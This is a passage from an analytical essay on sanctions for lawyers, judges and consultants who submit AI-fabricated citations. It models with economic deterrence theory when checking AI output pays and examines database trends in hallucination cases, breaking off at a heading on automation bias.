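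Opposing lawyers caught Hancock and both judges, as they had caught Mata's lawyers. The opposing lawyers were paid to read the documents closely and stood to gain from finding a mistake. Nobody was in that position with Deloitte's report, and the department had already accepted it when an outsider happened to recognise that the sources were wrong.

Judges have someone paid to check them, but no one in the courtroom can punish them. In research, conferences can reject papers and arXiv can ban authors, but few people have a strong reason to look up the references. A consultant's client can withhold payment or hire someone else, but only if it learns of the error.

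These differences also distort the statistics. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a tracker that had 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers and only 16 judges. This does not show that judges are more careful, because there are far fewer of them and a lawyer who notices a fake citation in a ruling that favours her client has little reason to mention it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it did not systematically track official action over AI in court filings.

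### Principle, or no forum?

Judges are treated gently for a respectable reason. If politicians could punish judges for mistaken rulings, they could also punish them for unwelcome ones. The usual remedy for judicial error is therefore an appeal, and litigants cannot sue a judge for damages over a decision.

Appeals correct some of these errors. *Ethical Issues with Judicial Use of Generative AI* (Hoeflich, 2026) describes a California court that relied on an invented citation when it refused a protective order in a child abuse case. The appeal court reversed the decision, holding that a judge who relies in material part on fictional cases abuses their discretion, even if real law would have led to the same result. But the family had to bring the appeal, and the reversal carried no penalty for the judge.

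Judicial independence protects a judge's view of the law and the facts. A penalty for failing to check that a quotation exists need not threaten it, particularly if other judges impose the penalty, because the quotation's existence is not a matter of judicial opinion. Portugal has opened disciplinary proceedings for gross negligence against judges whose rulings cited non-existent precedents, according to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026). Spain's judicial council fined a judge who had drafted a ruling with ChatGPT, but the €1,000 fine was for disclosing case data to the chatbot. The council rejected a proposed 15-day suspension for "unacceptable ignorance".

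In the United States too, a 1980 statute lets anyone complain about a federal judge to the regional appeals court, where a council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. The chief judge can dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, and can close one if the accused judge has already taken appropriate corrective action. That second ground resembles Rule 11's 21-day withdrawal period. Neals and Wingate both withdrew their orders, so some leniency would be consistent with how courts treat lawyers, though it would be easier to defend if they had explained the cause in July.

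A more practical obstacle is that the people best placed to complain are lawyers who may have to appear before the same judge again. In their letter, CorMedix's lawyers listed Neals's errors but did not suggest that AI might have caused them.

A San Diego case allows a nearly direct comparison, because a lawyer and a judicial officer both handled the same fake citations. An appeal court fined the lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases in a dispute over a dog. A family court commissioner had approved an order containing the fakes, and the court warned that judges must verify authorities before signing. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that the commissioner is now a judge. The lawyer's repetition justifies some of the difference in treatment, but not all of it, since the commissioner's signature gave the fakes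 legal force.

The argument from principle is weaker for consultants. Deloitte and the department were experienced parties who could agree their own terms, and a consultant's report, unlike a court order, binds nobody. But the jobseekers whose benefits depend on the system under review had no say in those terms. Consulting also requires no licence, so no regulator has a general power to suspend a careless consultant. The outcome was light mostly for that reason. A client can partly make up for the lack of a regulator by writing a larger refund for fabricated sources into the contract, although Australian courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the client's interest in accurate work.

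## How large must a penalty be to make checking worthwhile?

A contract that requires a larger refund might make a consultancy check its sources, and a larger fine might make a lawyer open the cases she cites. The penalty needed depends on how much checking costs, how likely a source is to be fabricated, and how likely someone is to notice.

### The decision to check

The usual starting point is Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Gary Becker, an economist, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending their time another way. Offenders need no unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. For a professional using AI, the offence is passing on its output unchecked, and the gain is the time saved. Four quantities then matter:

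- B, the burden: what it costs to check the whole document, mostly in the professional's time.
- P, the probability that the unchecked document contains at least one fabrication.
- D, the detection rate: the probability that someone able to act on a fabrication notices it.
- S, the penalty that follows detection, in money.

A professional who cares only about money will check when B < P × D × S. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

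This predicts what a self-interested person will do, whereas a similar formula from American negligence law describes what a careful person should do. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) considered a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He wrote that liability "depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P", as quoted in Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. B is again the burden of taking care, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss it would cause. Under the Hand formula, a lawyer is negligent if the burden of checking would have been less than the expected harm from not checking.

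Suppose a brief has 20 citations and checking them all takes $500 of the lawyer's time, or about six minutes per citation at the average rate in Eaton's case. Suppose also that someone notices a fake 30% of the time and that the penalty is $5,000, as in *Mata*. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true detection rate.

If each citation independently has probability q of being fake, the chance that at least one of n citations is fake is P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses two of the rates Liu and colleagues measured, 6.57% for GPT-5.1 and 1.23% for an older but more accurate version of GPT-4o.

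| | q = 6.57% | q = 1.23% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one fake (P) | 74% | 22% |
| Expected penalty (P × D × S) | $1,115 | $329 |
| Cost of checking (B) | $500 | $500 |
| Self-interested choice | Check | Don't check |
| Smallest penalty that makes checking pay | About $2,200 | About $7,600 |

The calculation assumes that the lawyer knows all these figures, is indifferent to risk, and catches every fake if she checks. It also assumes that detection always brings the full penalty, though it did not in *Cohen*. If only half of the detected fakes led to a penalty, the expected penalty at the higher rate would drop to $557, and checking would barely be worthwhile.

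Fakes may not be independent of each other either. In the simulation by Restrepo and colleagues, the unsettled legal question in the prompt led the model into error after six correct passages. If real systems behave similarly, a lawyer who checks only the opening paragraphs learns little about the rest. She would do better to start with the authorities cited for her most novel argument.

Checking only some of the citations is poor value, because one remaining fake triggers the full penalty. At the 6.57% rate, checking one citation and leaving the other 19 unchecked reduces the expected penalty by only $27, while checking the last one after clearing the other 19 reduces it by $99. A fixed penalty therefore encourages a self-interested lawyer to check either all the citations or none.

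### Better models weaken a fixed penalty

The lawyer in the example stops checking once the fabrication rate falls below about 2% per citation. If every lawyer were like her, replacing a model that fabricates 6.57% of citations with one that fabricates 1.23% would raise the share of briefs filed with a fake citation from zero to 22%. But lawyers' time costs differ, so they would not all stop at once, and those who never checked would file fewer fakes with the better model. Still, a more accurate model gives lawyers who check because of the penalty less reason to continue.

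The next table shows the smallest penalty that would make a $500 check of 20 citations worthwhile. Leading current models with a live database rarely invent a case, so the bottom row is closer to their performance.

| Fabrication rate per citation | 10% detection | 30% detection | 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | $6,700 | $2,200 | $1,100 |
| 1.23% | $22,800 | $7,600 | $3,800 |
| 0.1% | $252,000 | $84,000 | $42,000 |

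A court is unlikely to fine a lawyer $84,000 for one careless citation, but lowering the cost of checking can also make it worthwhile. If software could look up all 20 cases for $10, a penalty of about $1,700 would be enough even at the 0.1% rate.

A fixed penalty is also a problem for long documents. With 30% detection, a $5,000 penalty costs a lawyer at most $1,500 on average, even if a fake is certain. At $25 per citation, checking a brief with more than 60 citations costs more than that. A penalty per fake, like Oregon's, avoids this problem because the expected total grows with the number of citations. But Oregon's $500 is too low to make checking worthwhile in this example. The expected penalty for an unchecked citation would be about $10 at the higher fabrication rate and $2 at the lower, compared with $25 to check it.

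### Reputation, pride and false confidence

Lawyers care about more than fines. Let R be the business a professional loses if a fabrication becomes public, and G the value they place on doing the job properly whether or not anyone finds out. The condition for checking becomes B < P × D × (S + R) + G.

Modest values are enough to change the decision. At the 1.23% rate, the lawyer will check if being caught would also lose her about $2,600 of work, or roughly ten hours at $254 an hour. Losing one good client would cost far more, so reputation probably matters more than most of the fines courts have imposed. This supports Judge Manasco's decision in *Johnson v. Dunn* to make the lawyers send her order to their clients, which increases R without a fine. Pride doesn't depend on detection, since someone who would feel $200 worse about filing unchecked work would feel that way even if nobody looked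 up a case.

Lawyers most likely still file unchecked text, despite the value of their reputations, because they misjudge the risk. Becker did not assume that people have perfect knowledge, and people act on the probability they believe in. Steven Schwartz took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, so for him P was close to zero and the expected penalty was small, however large the penalty itself. A lawyer who believes the rate is 0.1% when it is really 1.23% would need the threat of an $84,000 penalty to make checking seem worthwhile, while $7,600 would be enough for a well-informed colleague. An accurate warning about the tool would do more to make such lawyers check than a larger fine.

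Deadlines also affect B, the burden of checking at a given moment. If a lawyer has an hour left to file, two hours of checking could mean missing the deadline and losing the client's claim. A penalty that would normally get the lawyer to check may then have no effect, though it might persuade them to start earlier next time.

### Raising the penalty when few are caught

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys research on how public authorities should detect and punish violations. In the basic theory, an authority that catches only some offenders should raise the penalty to make up for those it misses. The usual formula is S = L ÷ D, where S is the penalty, L is the harm and D is the detection rate. If a filed fake causes $3,000 of harm on average and someone notices 30% of them, the penalty should be $10,000. The lawyer then expects to pay $3,000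 for each brief she files with a fake in it, so her own interest leads her to the same decision as the Hand formula.

Costs orders have no such multiplier. The lawyer repays an opponent who noticed the fabrication but pays nothing when nobody notices, so on average she pays for less harm than she causes. An American judge using inherent power cannot add a multiplier, because *Goodyear* limits the award to compensation.

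The multiplier also shows when more checking would be wasteful. At the 1.23% rate, a $500 check satisfies the Hand formula only if a filed fake causes at least $2,280 of harm on average. If the average harm is lower, a $7,600 penalty would make lawyers spend more on checking than the checking would save others.

It is unclear whether the average harm is that large. Judge Wilner's fees for dealing with the fakes in *Lacey* were about $26,100, but cases that lead to a published dispute are probably among the most expensive. The fakes in *Cohen* supported a point that nobody disputed. But an unnoticed fake can lead a court to decide a case wrongly, and that harm never appears in a legal bill. Courts mostly avoid the question by requiring lawyers to read what they cite, whatever the odds of finding a fake. This requirement is sensible for confirming that a case exists, since a lookup takes seconds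 and almost any plausible estimate of harm would justify it.

### Why not make the penalty enormous?

Finding offenders costs money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if people are indifferent to risk, halving the detection rate and doubling the penalty saves money without changing deterrence. The cheapest policy is then to catch almost nobody and punish those few ruinously. But experienced judges believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and in Becker's model this is true of offenders who like taking risks. For them, doubling the penalty does not fully make up for halving the detection rate.

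Using large fines to make up for low detection is also unfair. With 10% detection, the one lawyer who is caught pays for the nine who escape. At the 1.23% rate, her fine would have to be about $22,800, even if her opponent had spent only ten minutes finding the fake. Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if they think the punishment is too harsh. A judge who must choose between a ruinous fine and nothing may accept a weak excuse, which lowers the actual expected penalty.

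A fine also cannot take more than a person has, so a court that needs a harsher penalty has to use something other than money, such as a suspension. In Becker's analysis, society loses little from a fine because it transfers money from one person to another, whereas other punishments usually hurt people besides the offender. When a tribunal suspends a lawyer, for example, her clients have to find someone new.

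The last limit is marginal deterrence, the principle that a worse act should bring a heavier penalty, so that someone who has already done wrong still has a reason not to go further. The economist George Stigler introduced the term in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974).

Suppose an opponent asks a lawyer about a citation that she now realises is fake. If she admits it, she pays S. If she lies, there is a probability x that someone exposes the lie, in which case she pays S plus an extra penalty for lying. Telling the truth is cheaper only if the extra penalty is more than S × (1 − x) ÷ x. With a 60% chance of exposure, it has to be more than two-thirds of S:

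| Penalty for the careless citation | Extra penalty needed to deter a lie |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | More than $3,333 |
| $50,000 | More than $33,333 |
| Loss of licence | Nothing heavier left within professional discipline |

A tribunal that ended careers for a first careless citation would give every careless lawyer a reason to lie about it. Tribunals can avoid this by suspending lawyers who lie and reprimanding those who admit the mistake, as in the cases of Lee and Reeves.

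### A discount for owning up first

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how large a discount an authority can offer for confession without weakening deterrence. An offender who stays silent pays a penalty S with probability D. If she can instead report herself and pay D × S for certain, or slightly less, she will report. The offence costs her the same on average either way, so she is no more likely to commit it. The authority no longer has to find her, and if she dislikes risk, she is better off because the charge is certain.

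In the running example, D × S is 30% of $5,000, or $1,500. A lawyer who discovers a fake case after filing should therefore pay about $1,500 if she tells the court before anyone else notices, and $5,000 if she waits until someone else finds it. Once her opponent has asked about the fake case, it has already been detected, so she gets almost no discount under the same formula.

Penalty discounts discourage checking when they are large and given after detection. Suppose courts cut the $5,000 penalty by three-quarters for any lawyer who admitted the fake when challenged. At the 6.57% rate, the expected penalty would fall from $1,115 to $279. Since checking costs $500, a lawyer would stop checking.

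The theory is harder to apply to someone who has not checked. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done, and they extend the argument to accidents, such as a factory discharging a pollutant, that the firm reports when they happen. A factory can often detect a spill, but a lawyer who has not checked her citations doesn't know whether she has anything to report, and a $1,500 charge gives her no reason to find out.

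At the 6.57% rate, a late check would be worth its $500 cost only if the charge for reporting a fake were below about $830. She would still do better to check before filing, since she would then pay no charge. At the 1.23% rate, a late check would not be worth $500 even if correction were free, because it would save her only $329 on average. An amnesty could therefore persuade people like Crabill, who already know about a fake, to report it, but it would lead few others to check.

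Courts may also save less from confessions than Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests, because someone still has to check that the confession is complete. In *Lacey*, the lawyers' first correction was incomplete.

### Errors that few people notice

So far the example has treated all fabrications alike, but the detection rate is probably much higher for a non-existent case than for a misstated holding. The table separates the two. It assumes one minute to look up a case, 15 minutes to read it, and the same $5,000 penalty for either error. It also assumes that the brief is certain to contain a misstated holding, which maximizes the benefit of reading. The detection rates are guesses.

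| | Looking up 20 cases | Reading 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error it catches | Non-existent case | Misstated holding |
| Cost at $254 an hour | $85 | $1,270 |
| Chance that the brief contains the error | 22% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 5% |
| Expected penalty | $658 | $250 |
| Worth doing? | Yes | No |

A self-interested lawyer would look up every case but read none of them unless the penalty for a misstated holding exceeded $25,400.

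Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how strong incentives can make this kind of problem worse. When a job has several parts, an incentive affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They showed that if one part of a job is hard to measure, an employer should weaken the incentives for other parts that compete with it for time, and that a fixed wage with no bonus is sometimes best.

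A lawyer with two hours before a deadline faces the same kind of choice. If a court doubles the penalty for citing non-existent cases, she has more reason to search a second database and compare every name and page number. That leaves her less time to read the cases. Her brief may then cite only real cases but include several that do not support her argument, which is usually the more harmful error.

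This does not justify light penalties for citing invented cases. A fixed wage works for teachers only if they teach reasonably well without a bonus, and the lawyers in these cases did not check without a threat. Looking up a case also takes much less time than reading it, and opening it is the first step towards reading it, so the two tasks compete less than drilling and creative teaching do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more useful advice here is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A paralegal could confirm that each case exists while the lawyer checks what it decided.

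Better detection would help too. In the example, reading becomes worthwhile once about 25% of misstated holdings are detected. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools caught 83% of misrepresented holdings and 95% of altered quotations, so an opponent with a similar checker could find many errors that now go unnoticed. But only about 41% of the passages it flagged were false. A version of Claude was right about 76% of the passages it flagged, but missed more than a third of the errors. An opponent would still have to read the cases cited in the flagged passages, though that is less work than reading every case in the brief.

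### When penalties deter too much

A penalty that is too heavy can also discourage careful use of AI. Suppose the tool saves a lawyer $1,500 on a brief and she spends $500 checking the result, leaving her $1,000 better off. Even a careful check leaves a 1% chance that a fake slips through. If a fake that slips through has a 30% chance of being detected, a penalty above about $333,000 would outweigh her $1,000 gain, and she would go back to working without AI. A fine is unlikely to be that large, but losing a career could easily cost as much. Courts can avoid this problem by sparing lawyers who checked properly and still missed something. Lawyers could then protect themselves from punishment by checking, and careful ones could keep using AI.

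Liu and colleagues warn that litigants without lawyers may stop using AI if they face large sanctions and cannot reliably verify its output. Commercial US legal databases can charge as much as $100 per query, so 20 searches could cost $2,000. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers judgments from all the country's courts. The same penalty could therefore lead a Canadian litigant to check AI output and an American one to stop using AI, even though the American may have no other help with the case.

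Others may keep using AI and hide it. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires any brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page, as Restrepo and colleagues note. Suppose opponents look harder at briefs with such a disclosure, which doubles the detection rate to 60%. At the 1.23% rate, a lawyer who discloses faces an expected penalty of $658 for not checking, so she spends $500 on a check. If she hides her use of AI and skips the check, her expected penalty is only $329. To remove that advantage, a court would need to add at least $2,600 to the penalty whenever a detected fake came from undisclosed AI. It would also need to be able to prove where the fake came from.

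Hiding AI use from colleagues is more dangerous, because they may be the last people to see the citation before the judge. The partner in *Lacey* didn't mention AI when he sent his outline. Nothing suggests he kept quiet out of fear, but a lawyer who expects to lose her job for using a chatbot has a strong reason not to mention it either.

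## Have penalties reduced the number of fabrications reaching courts?

Courts have penalised fabricated citations since 2023, but nobody has shown that fewer now reach judges as a result. The expected-penalty calculation does predict that more people will check AI output as penalties become larger or more likely. However, the main record counts court decisions about fabrications, not the fabrications themselves. That count rose steeply through 2025 and seems to have fallen in 2026, but either penalties or better AI tools could explain the fall.

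### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. According to Robert, he finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, he also asks readers to send him any he has missed. He includes a decision if the court gave AI use more than a passing mention and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, an opponent's accusation is not enough. Not every entry involves a fake citation; one of the earliest concerns a Brazilian lawyer who sent the country's electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

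A fabrication enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or a reader finds the ruling. So it misses fakes that nobody caught, fakes that a lawyer withdrew before any ruling, and rulings that never became public.

Other lists use different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with AI problems. In one, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 entries for the whole UK, including suspected and disputed ones.

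### The totals

The database held 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334. Demir counted 2,203 in October, more than half of which (1,264) dated from 2026.

Vaquill (2026) downloaded the data on 12 October and broke it down further:

| Group | Decisions |
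|---|---|
| Worldwide | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US, people representing themselves | 885 |
| US, lawyers | 587 |
| US lawyers in 2023 | 4 |
| US lawyers in 2024 | 14 |
| US lawyers in 2025 | 207 |
| US lawyers in 2026, to early October | 361 |

The United States accounts for 68% of the entries, partly because its court records are easier to search.

The worldwide count of decisions peaked early in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

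Some of that fall may disappear as late entries arrive. In early April the database had just over 1,200 decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). If Robert's quarters go by the date of the decision, the November version has about 1,406 decisions made by the end of March, so up to 200 of them must have been added after early April. The drop from the first quarter to the third is only 86, so if a similar number of decisions are still missing, adding them could eliminate it.

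### People whom discipline cannot reach

Most of the people in the database have no professional licence for a regulator to suspend. In the US, 59% of the entries concern people representing themselves. The share in Lee's UK list is 64%, although that includes lawyers acting for themselves. Courts can still fine self-represented litigants, make them pay costs or dismiss their claims.

They are also less likely to hear about other people's penalties. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of about 2.8 million US federal filings, looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints from people without lawyers. The complaints with these signs came disproportionately from first-time filers. Someone who sues only once has had no earlier warning from a judge and probably doesn't read legal news.

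People without lawyers brought about 11% of US federal civil cases for two decades, then 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to The Decoder. The total number of fabrications could therefore rise even if every lawyer became more careful.

The figures for lawyers are a better test of professional penalties, and they kept rising in 2026. US entries involving lawyers averaged 17 a month in 2025 and about 39 a month in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped in 2023 that the story of *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that hope naive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm, apologised in April 2026 for a filing that contained AI hallucinations.

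### Why a rising count does not show that penalties fail

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco treated the number of cases as a sign that fines don't deter. But that number depends on how many filings people prepare with AI, how many of those contain a fake, and how many of the fakes lead to a ruling. Penalties are supposed to reduce the second by making more people check the AI's output.

The table shows three invented years. It assumes that anyone who checks a filing catches every fake in it.

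| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Chance that an unchecked filing contains a fake | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of filings that someone checks | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Filings with a fake that reach a court | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Rate per AI-assisted filing | 4% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Share of those fakes that lead to a ruling | 10% | 15% | 15% |
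| Rulings that a database could count | 40 | 120 | 90 |

The number of rulings triples between the first and second years, although people check more and the fabrication rate per filing halves. This is because AI use quadruples and judges and opponents get better at spotting fakes. In the third year the number of rulings falls, although people check less, because the tools have improved. Someone who looked only at the last row would wrongly conclude that penalties had failed in the second year and worked in the third.

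In the second year, judges still receive twice as many filings with fabrications as before. Penalties can make individual lawyers more careful without reducing the total number of these filings.

eDiscovery Today raises an objection to the idea that people have merely become better at finding these cases. If so, why has nobody found a large number of old ones from 2023 and 2024? The answer is that Charlotin searches for rulings. If a judge in 2023 relied on a fake case without noticing, no ruling discusses it, and no search of rulings will find it now. Closer attention from judges adds new entries without adding old ones.

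Attention to citations has increased, especially for firms with a previous hallucination incident. After the law firm Gordon Rees had one such incident, an opponent accused it of another. Patrice (2026), an editor at Above the Law, observed that every opponent now has a reason to check the firm's citations closely, whether or not the new accusation is true.

### How many filings use AI?

Calculating the rate of fabrication requires a count of all AI-assisted filings, including those without fabrications, and nobody has a good count. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes the most careful attempt so far. Researchers calibrated AI detectors by comparing filings from Charlotin's database, where they could be confident that someone had used AI, with filings written before ChatGPT. They then estimated how many recent complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) looked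 more like the AI-assisted filings. In Santa Clara County, California, the share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

AI use has grown enormously, so we would expect a large rise in fakes even if people had become more careful. But the estimate of AI use is too rough to calculate a rate of fabrication from the database. The same detector flagged from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

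Because the Stanford method looks for text that resembles filings with hallucinations, it may well also miss lawyers who research with AI, check the results and rewrite them in their own words. A fair rate would need to include their clean filings. Complaints tend to cite fewer cases than briefs, so the share of complaints drafted with AI may be a poor guide to the number of briefs at risk.

### Lawyers caught again after a sanction

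Penalties do not always stop the people who receive them from reoffending. In April 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined Raja Rajan, a New Jersey lawyer, $5,000 for his second use of invented citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026). Rajan could give no valid reason for not checking them. The judge ordered him to take more training in AI and legal ethics, and asked for proof of the relevant courses Rajan had already taken.

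In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado case, a judge imposed sanctions in July 2025 over a filing with nearly 30 defective citations. Ten months later the judge was dealing with another error by counsel, who had presented a trial court's decision as one from the federal appeals court. According to Vaquill's sanctions tracker, the judge remarked that counsel had already been sanctioned for "this exact type of error". The second mistake was much smaller, and the judge doubted that it was purely human but did not rule that out. A clearer example is Kathleen Wilson, who filed more invented authorities after her sanctions hearing in *Withers*.

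A lawyer's second sanction may punish a mistake made before the first sanction. Sawicki (2026), in *Conn. Atty Sanctioned For Another Case Of AI Misuse*, describes a Connecticut lawyer whose separate filings with AI errors all dated from June 2025. His later sanction is therefore not evidence of how he responded to the first.

These cases show that a sanction sometimes fails, but not how often. Suppose five of the US lawyers behind the 207 entries for 2025 were caught again in 2026. If each entry concerned a different lawyer, that would be 2.4% of them. The 361 entries for 2026 amount to less than 0.03% of the roughly 1.3 million US lawyers. The punished lawyers would seem more than 80 times as likely to offend as everyone else, but they were probably heavier and less careful users of AI to begin with, and their opponents now look harder for fabrications. The difference therefore wouldn't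 show that punishment makes lawyers careless.

### What would settle it

In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that because federal courts keep no standard data on sanctions, nobody can tell whether larger ones are a deterrent. He wants Congress to require an annual report, as it already does for sanctions on debtors' lawyers in bankruptcy cases. The report would show which courts are strict, but it would leave out undetected fabrications and filings that contained none.

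For a convincing study, researchers could draw a random sample of filings from court archives, look up every citation and calculate the share of filings that cite at least one non-existent case. They would not need to know who had used AI. Yin's audit of scientific papers shows that software can check citations on a large scale, though people would have to confirm the apparent fakes.

The researchers would then compare a court that became stricter with a similar one that did not. Oregon's Court of Appeals announced its tariff in December 2025. Suppose the share of filings with a fake fell from 3% to 1.5% there over the next year, and from 3% to 2.25% in a neighbouring state with no tariff. Better AI models would have helped both states equally, so Oregon's extra drop of 0.75 percentage points would be the best estimate of the tariff's effect. Researchers would need about 11,000 filings in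 each group to reliably tell a rate of 2% from one of 1.5%.

This design has two weaknesses. A court may become stricter because its problem is already getting worse. Lawyers everywhere also read about the same famous cases, which would make the tariff look less effective than it is.

Another design would show how a sanction affects the lawyer who receives it. Many US federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are much harsher than others. Lawyers caught with a first fake citation therefore face a lenient or harsh judge largely by chance. If researchers checked all these lawyers' later filings equally closely, they could see whether those assigned harsh judges filed fewer fakes. Equal checking would prevent extra scrutiny by opponents from distorting the result. But a single court has few such lawyers, so the study would have to combine data from many courts.

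### Certainty or severity?

Research on crime offers some guidance until someone does this work. In a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. People commit fewer crimes when they think they are likely to be caught, but lengthening already long prison sentences has little effect.

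Nagin noted that nearly all of the evidence on the "certainty" of punishment concerned the chance of being caught, not the chance that a court would punish someone after an arrest. For fabricated citations, the chance of being caught is the detection rate. His review therefore supports better checking by courts and opponents more than it supports a rule that judges must always impose a penalty.

Neither step is certain at present. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries in Vaquill's count, or 27%, record a payment of more than $1, and the median payment is $3,000. Some lawyers whose entries leave the payment blank may also have paid. But if someone notices 30% of fabrications, as in the earlier example, and 27% of the lawyers caught pay, a lawyer who files a fabrication has about an 8% chance of paying anything.

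The comparison with crime is imperfect. Unlike a burglar, a lawyer who trusts a chatbot may not realise that she is taking a risk, and a higher detection rate will not deter her until she hears about it. The evidence on severity is also mostly about long prison terms, so it doesn't show that lawyers would ignore the difference between a $1,000 fine and a suspension. That difference is a much bigger change for a professional than the difference between ten and eleven years in prison is for an offender.

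Detecting more fabrications may also be harder than it was in 2023, because they now often concern real cases, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) observed in *Fletcher*. If penalties and better tools remove the obvious fakes but leave the fabrications about real cases, the number of rulings will fall faster than the number of errors.

### When sanctions were mandatory

American courts have already tried making sanctions certain once a judge finds a breach. Rule 11 dates from 1938, but for decades it punished only bad faith, and lawyers seldom invoked it. A 1976 study by the law professor Michael Risinger found about two dozen reported disputes in the rule's first 38 years. In 1983 the rule's drafters introduced the duty of reasonable inquiry and required judges to sanction every violation. The sanction could include the opponent's legal fees.

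The number of reported decisions rose into the hundreds within about four years. The rule change had given lawyers more reason to complain and judges more to decide, and baseless filings are unlikely to have multiplied at that rate. Like Charlotin's database, the count reflected enforcement as well as misconduct.

Many of the new disputes were about the sanctions. A lawyer who proved a violation could recover fees, so a motion for sanctions might pay for itself. Accused lawyers fought back to defend their reputations, often on appeal. The committee that later revised the rule also found that the rule gave lawyers little reason to abandon a bad argument, and perhaps a reason to keep it, since withdrawing it could look like a confession and did not prevent a sanction. The 1993 revision made sanctions optional again and added the 21-day withdrawal period.

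In a 1991 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, about 80% of trial judges thought the mandatory rule's overall effect had been positive. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the 1993 change because lawyers could now file careless papers and withdraw them without penalty if anyone complained. But the survey recorded only judges' opinions, and nobody had measured how many baseless papers lawyers filed before and after 1983, so we can't tell from that decade whether mandatory sanctions deterred such filings.

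Automatic penalties for misstated holdings would bring back the old side disputes. An automatic penalty for citing a non-existent case would leave less to dispute, provided it was a fixed sum that did not depend on the lawyer's state of mind.

### Could a small fine make things worse?

A fixed fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the following weeks, lateness in the six centres rose to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed there after they dropped the fine.

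Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what the centre would do to a parent who was often late, then learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels.

Both could apply to a schedule of fines for fake citations. A lawyer who feared for her career might be relieved to learn that the fine in Oregon is $500 per fake case. Rajan asked the judge for a "modest deterrent penalty" of $950, which seems to treat the fine as the price of the mistake.

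But a lawyer's situation is very different from the parents'. The parents knew when they were late and received something useful for their money. A lawyer seldom knows that she is filing a fake, and she gains only from skipping the check. The parents also paid privately, while a lawyer's fine usually comes with a public ruling that clients and opponents can read, and sometimes with a referral, so she would find it hard to see $500 as the full price. A small fine with no published ruling or referral would be much closer to the one in Haifa.

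## Does fear of blame make people better at catching AI errors?

A lawyer's chance of catching an error in an AI tool's work is the chance that she checks it multiplied by the chance that her check finds the error. The threat of a penalty can directly raise the first chance, but not the second. Over time it may also raise the second, if fear leads her to take training or hand the job to someone more skilled, but that won't help with a brief due the same day.

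### Automation bias in the cockpit

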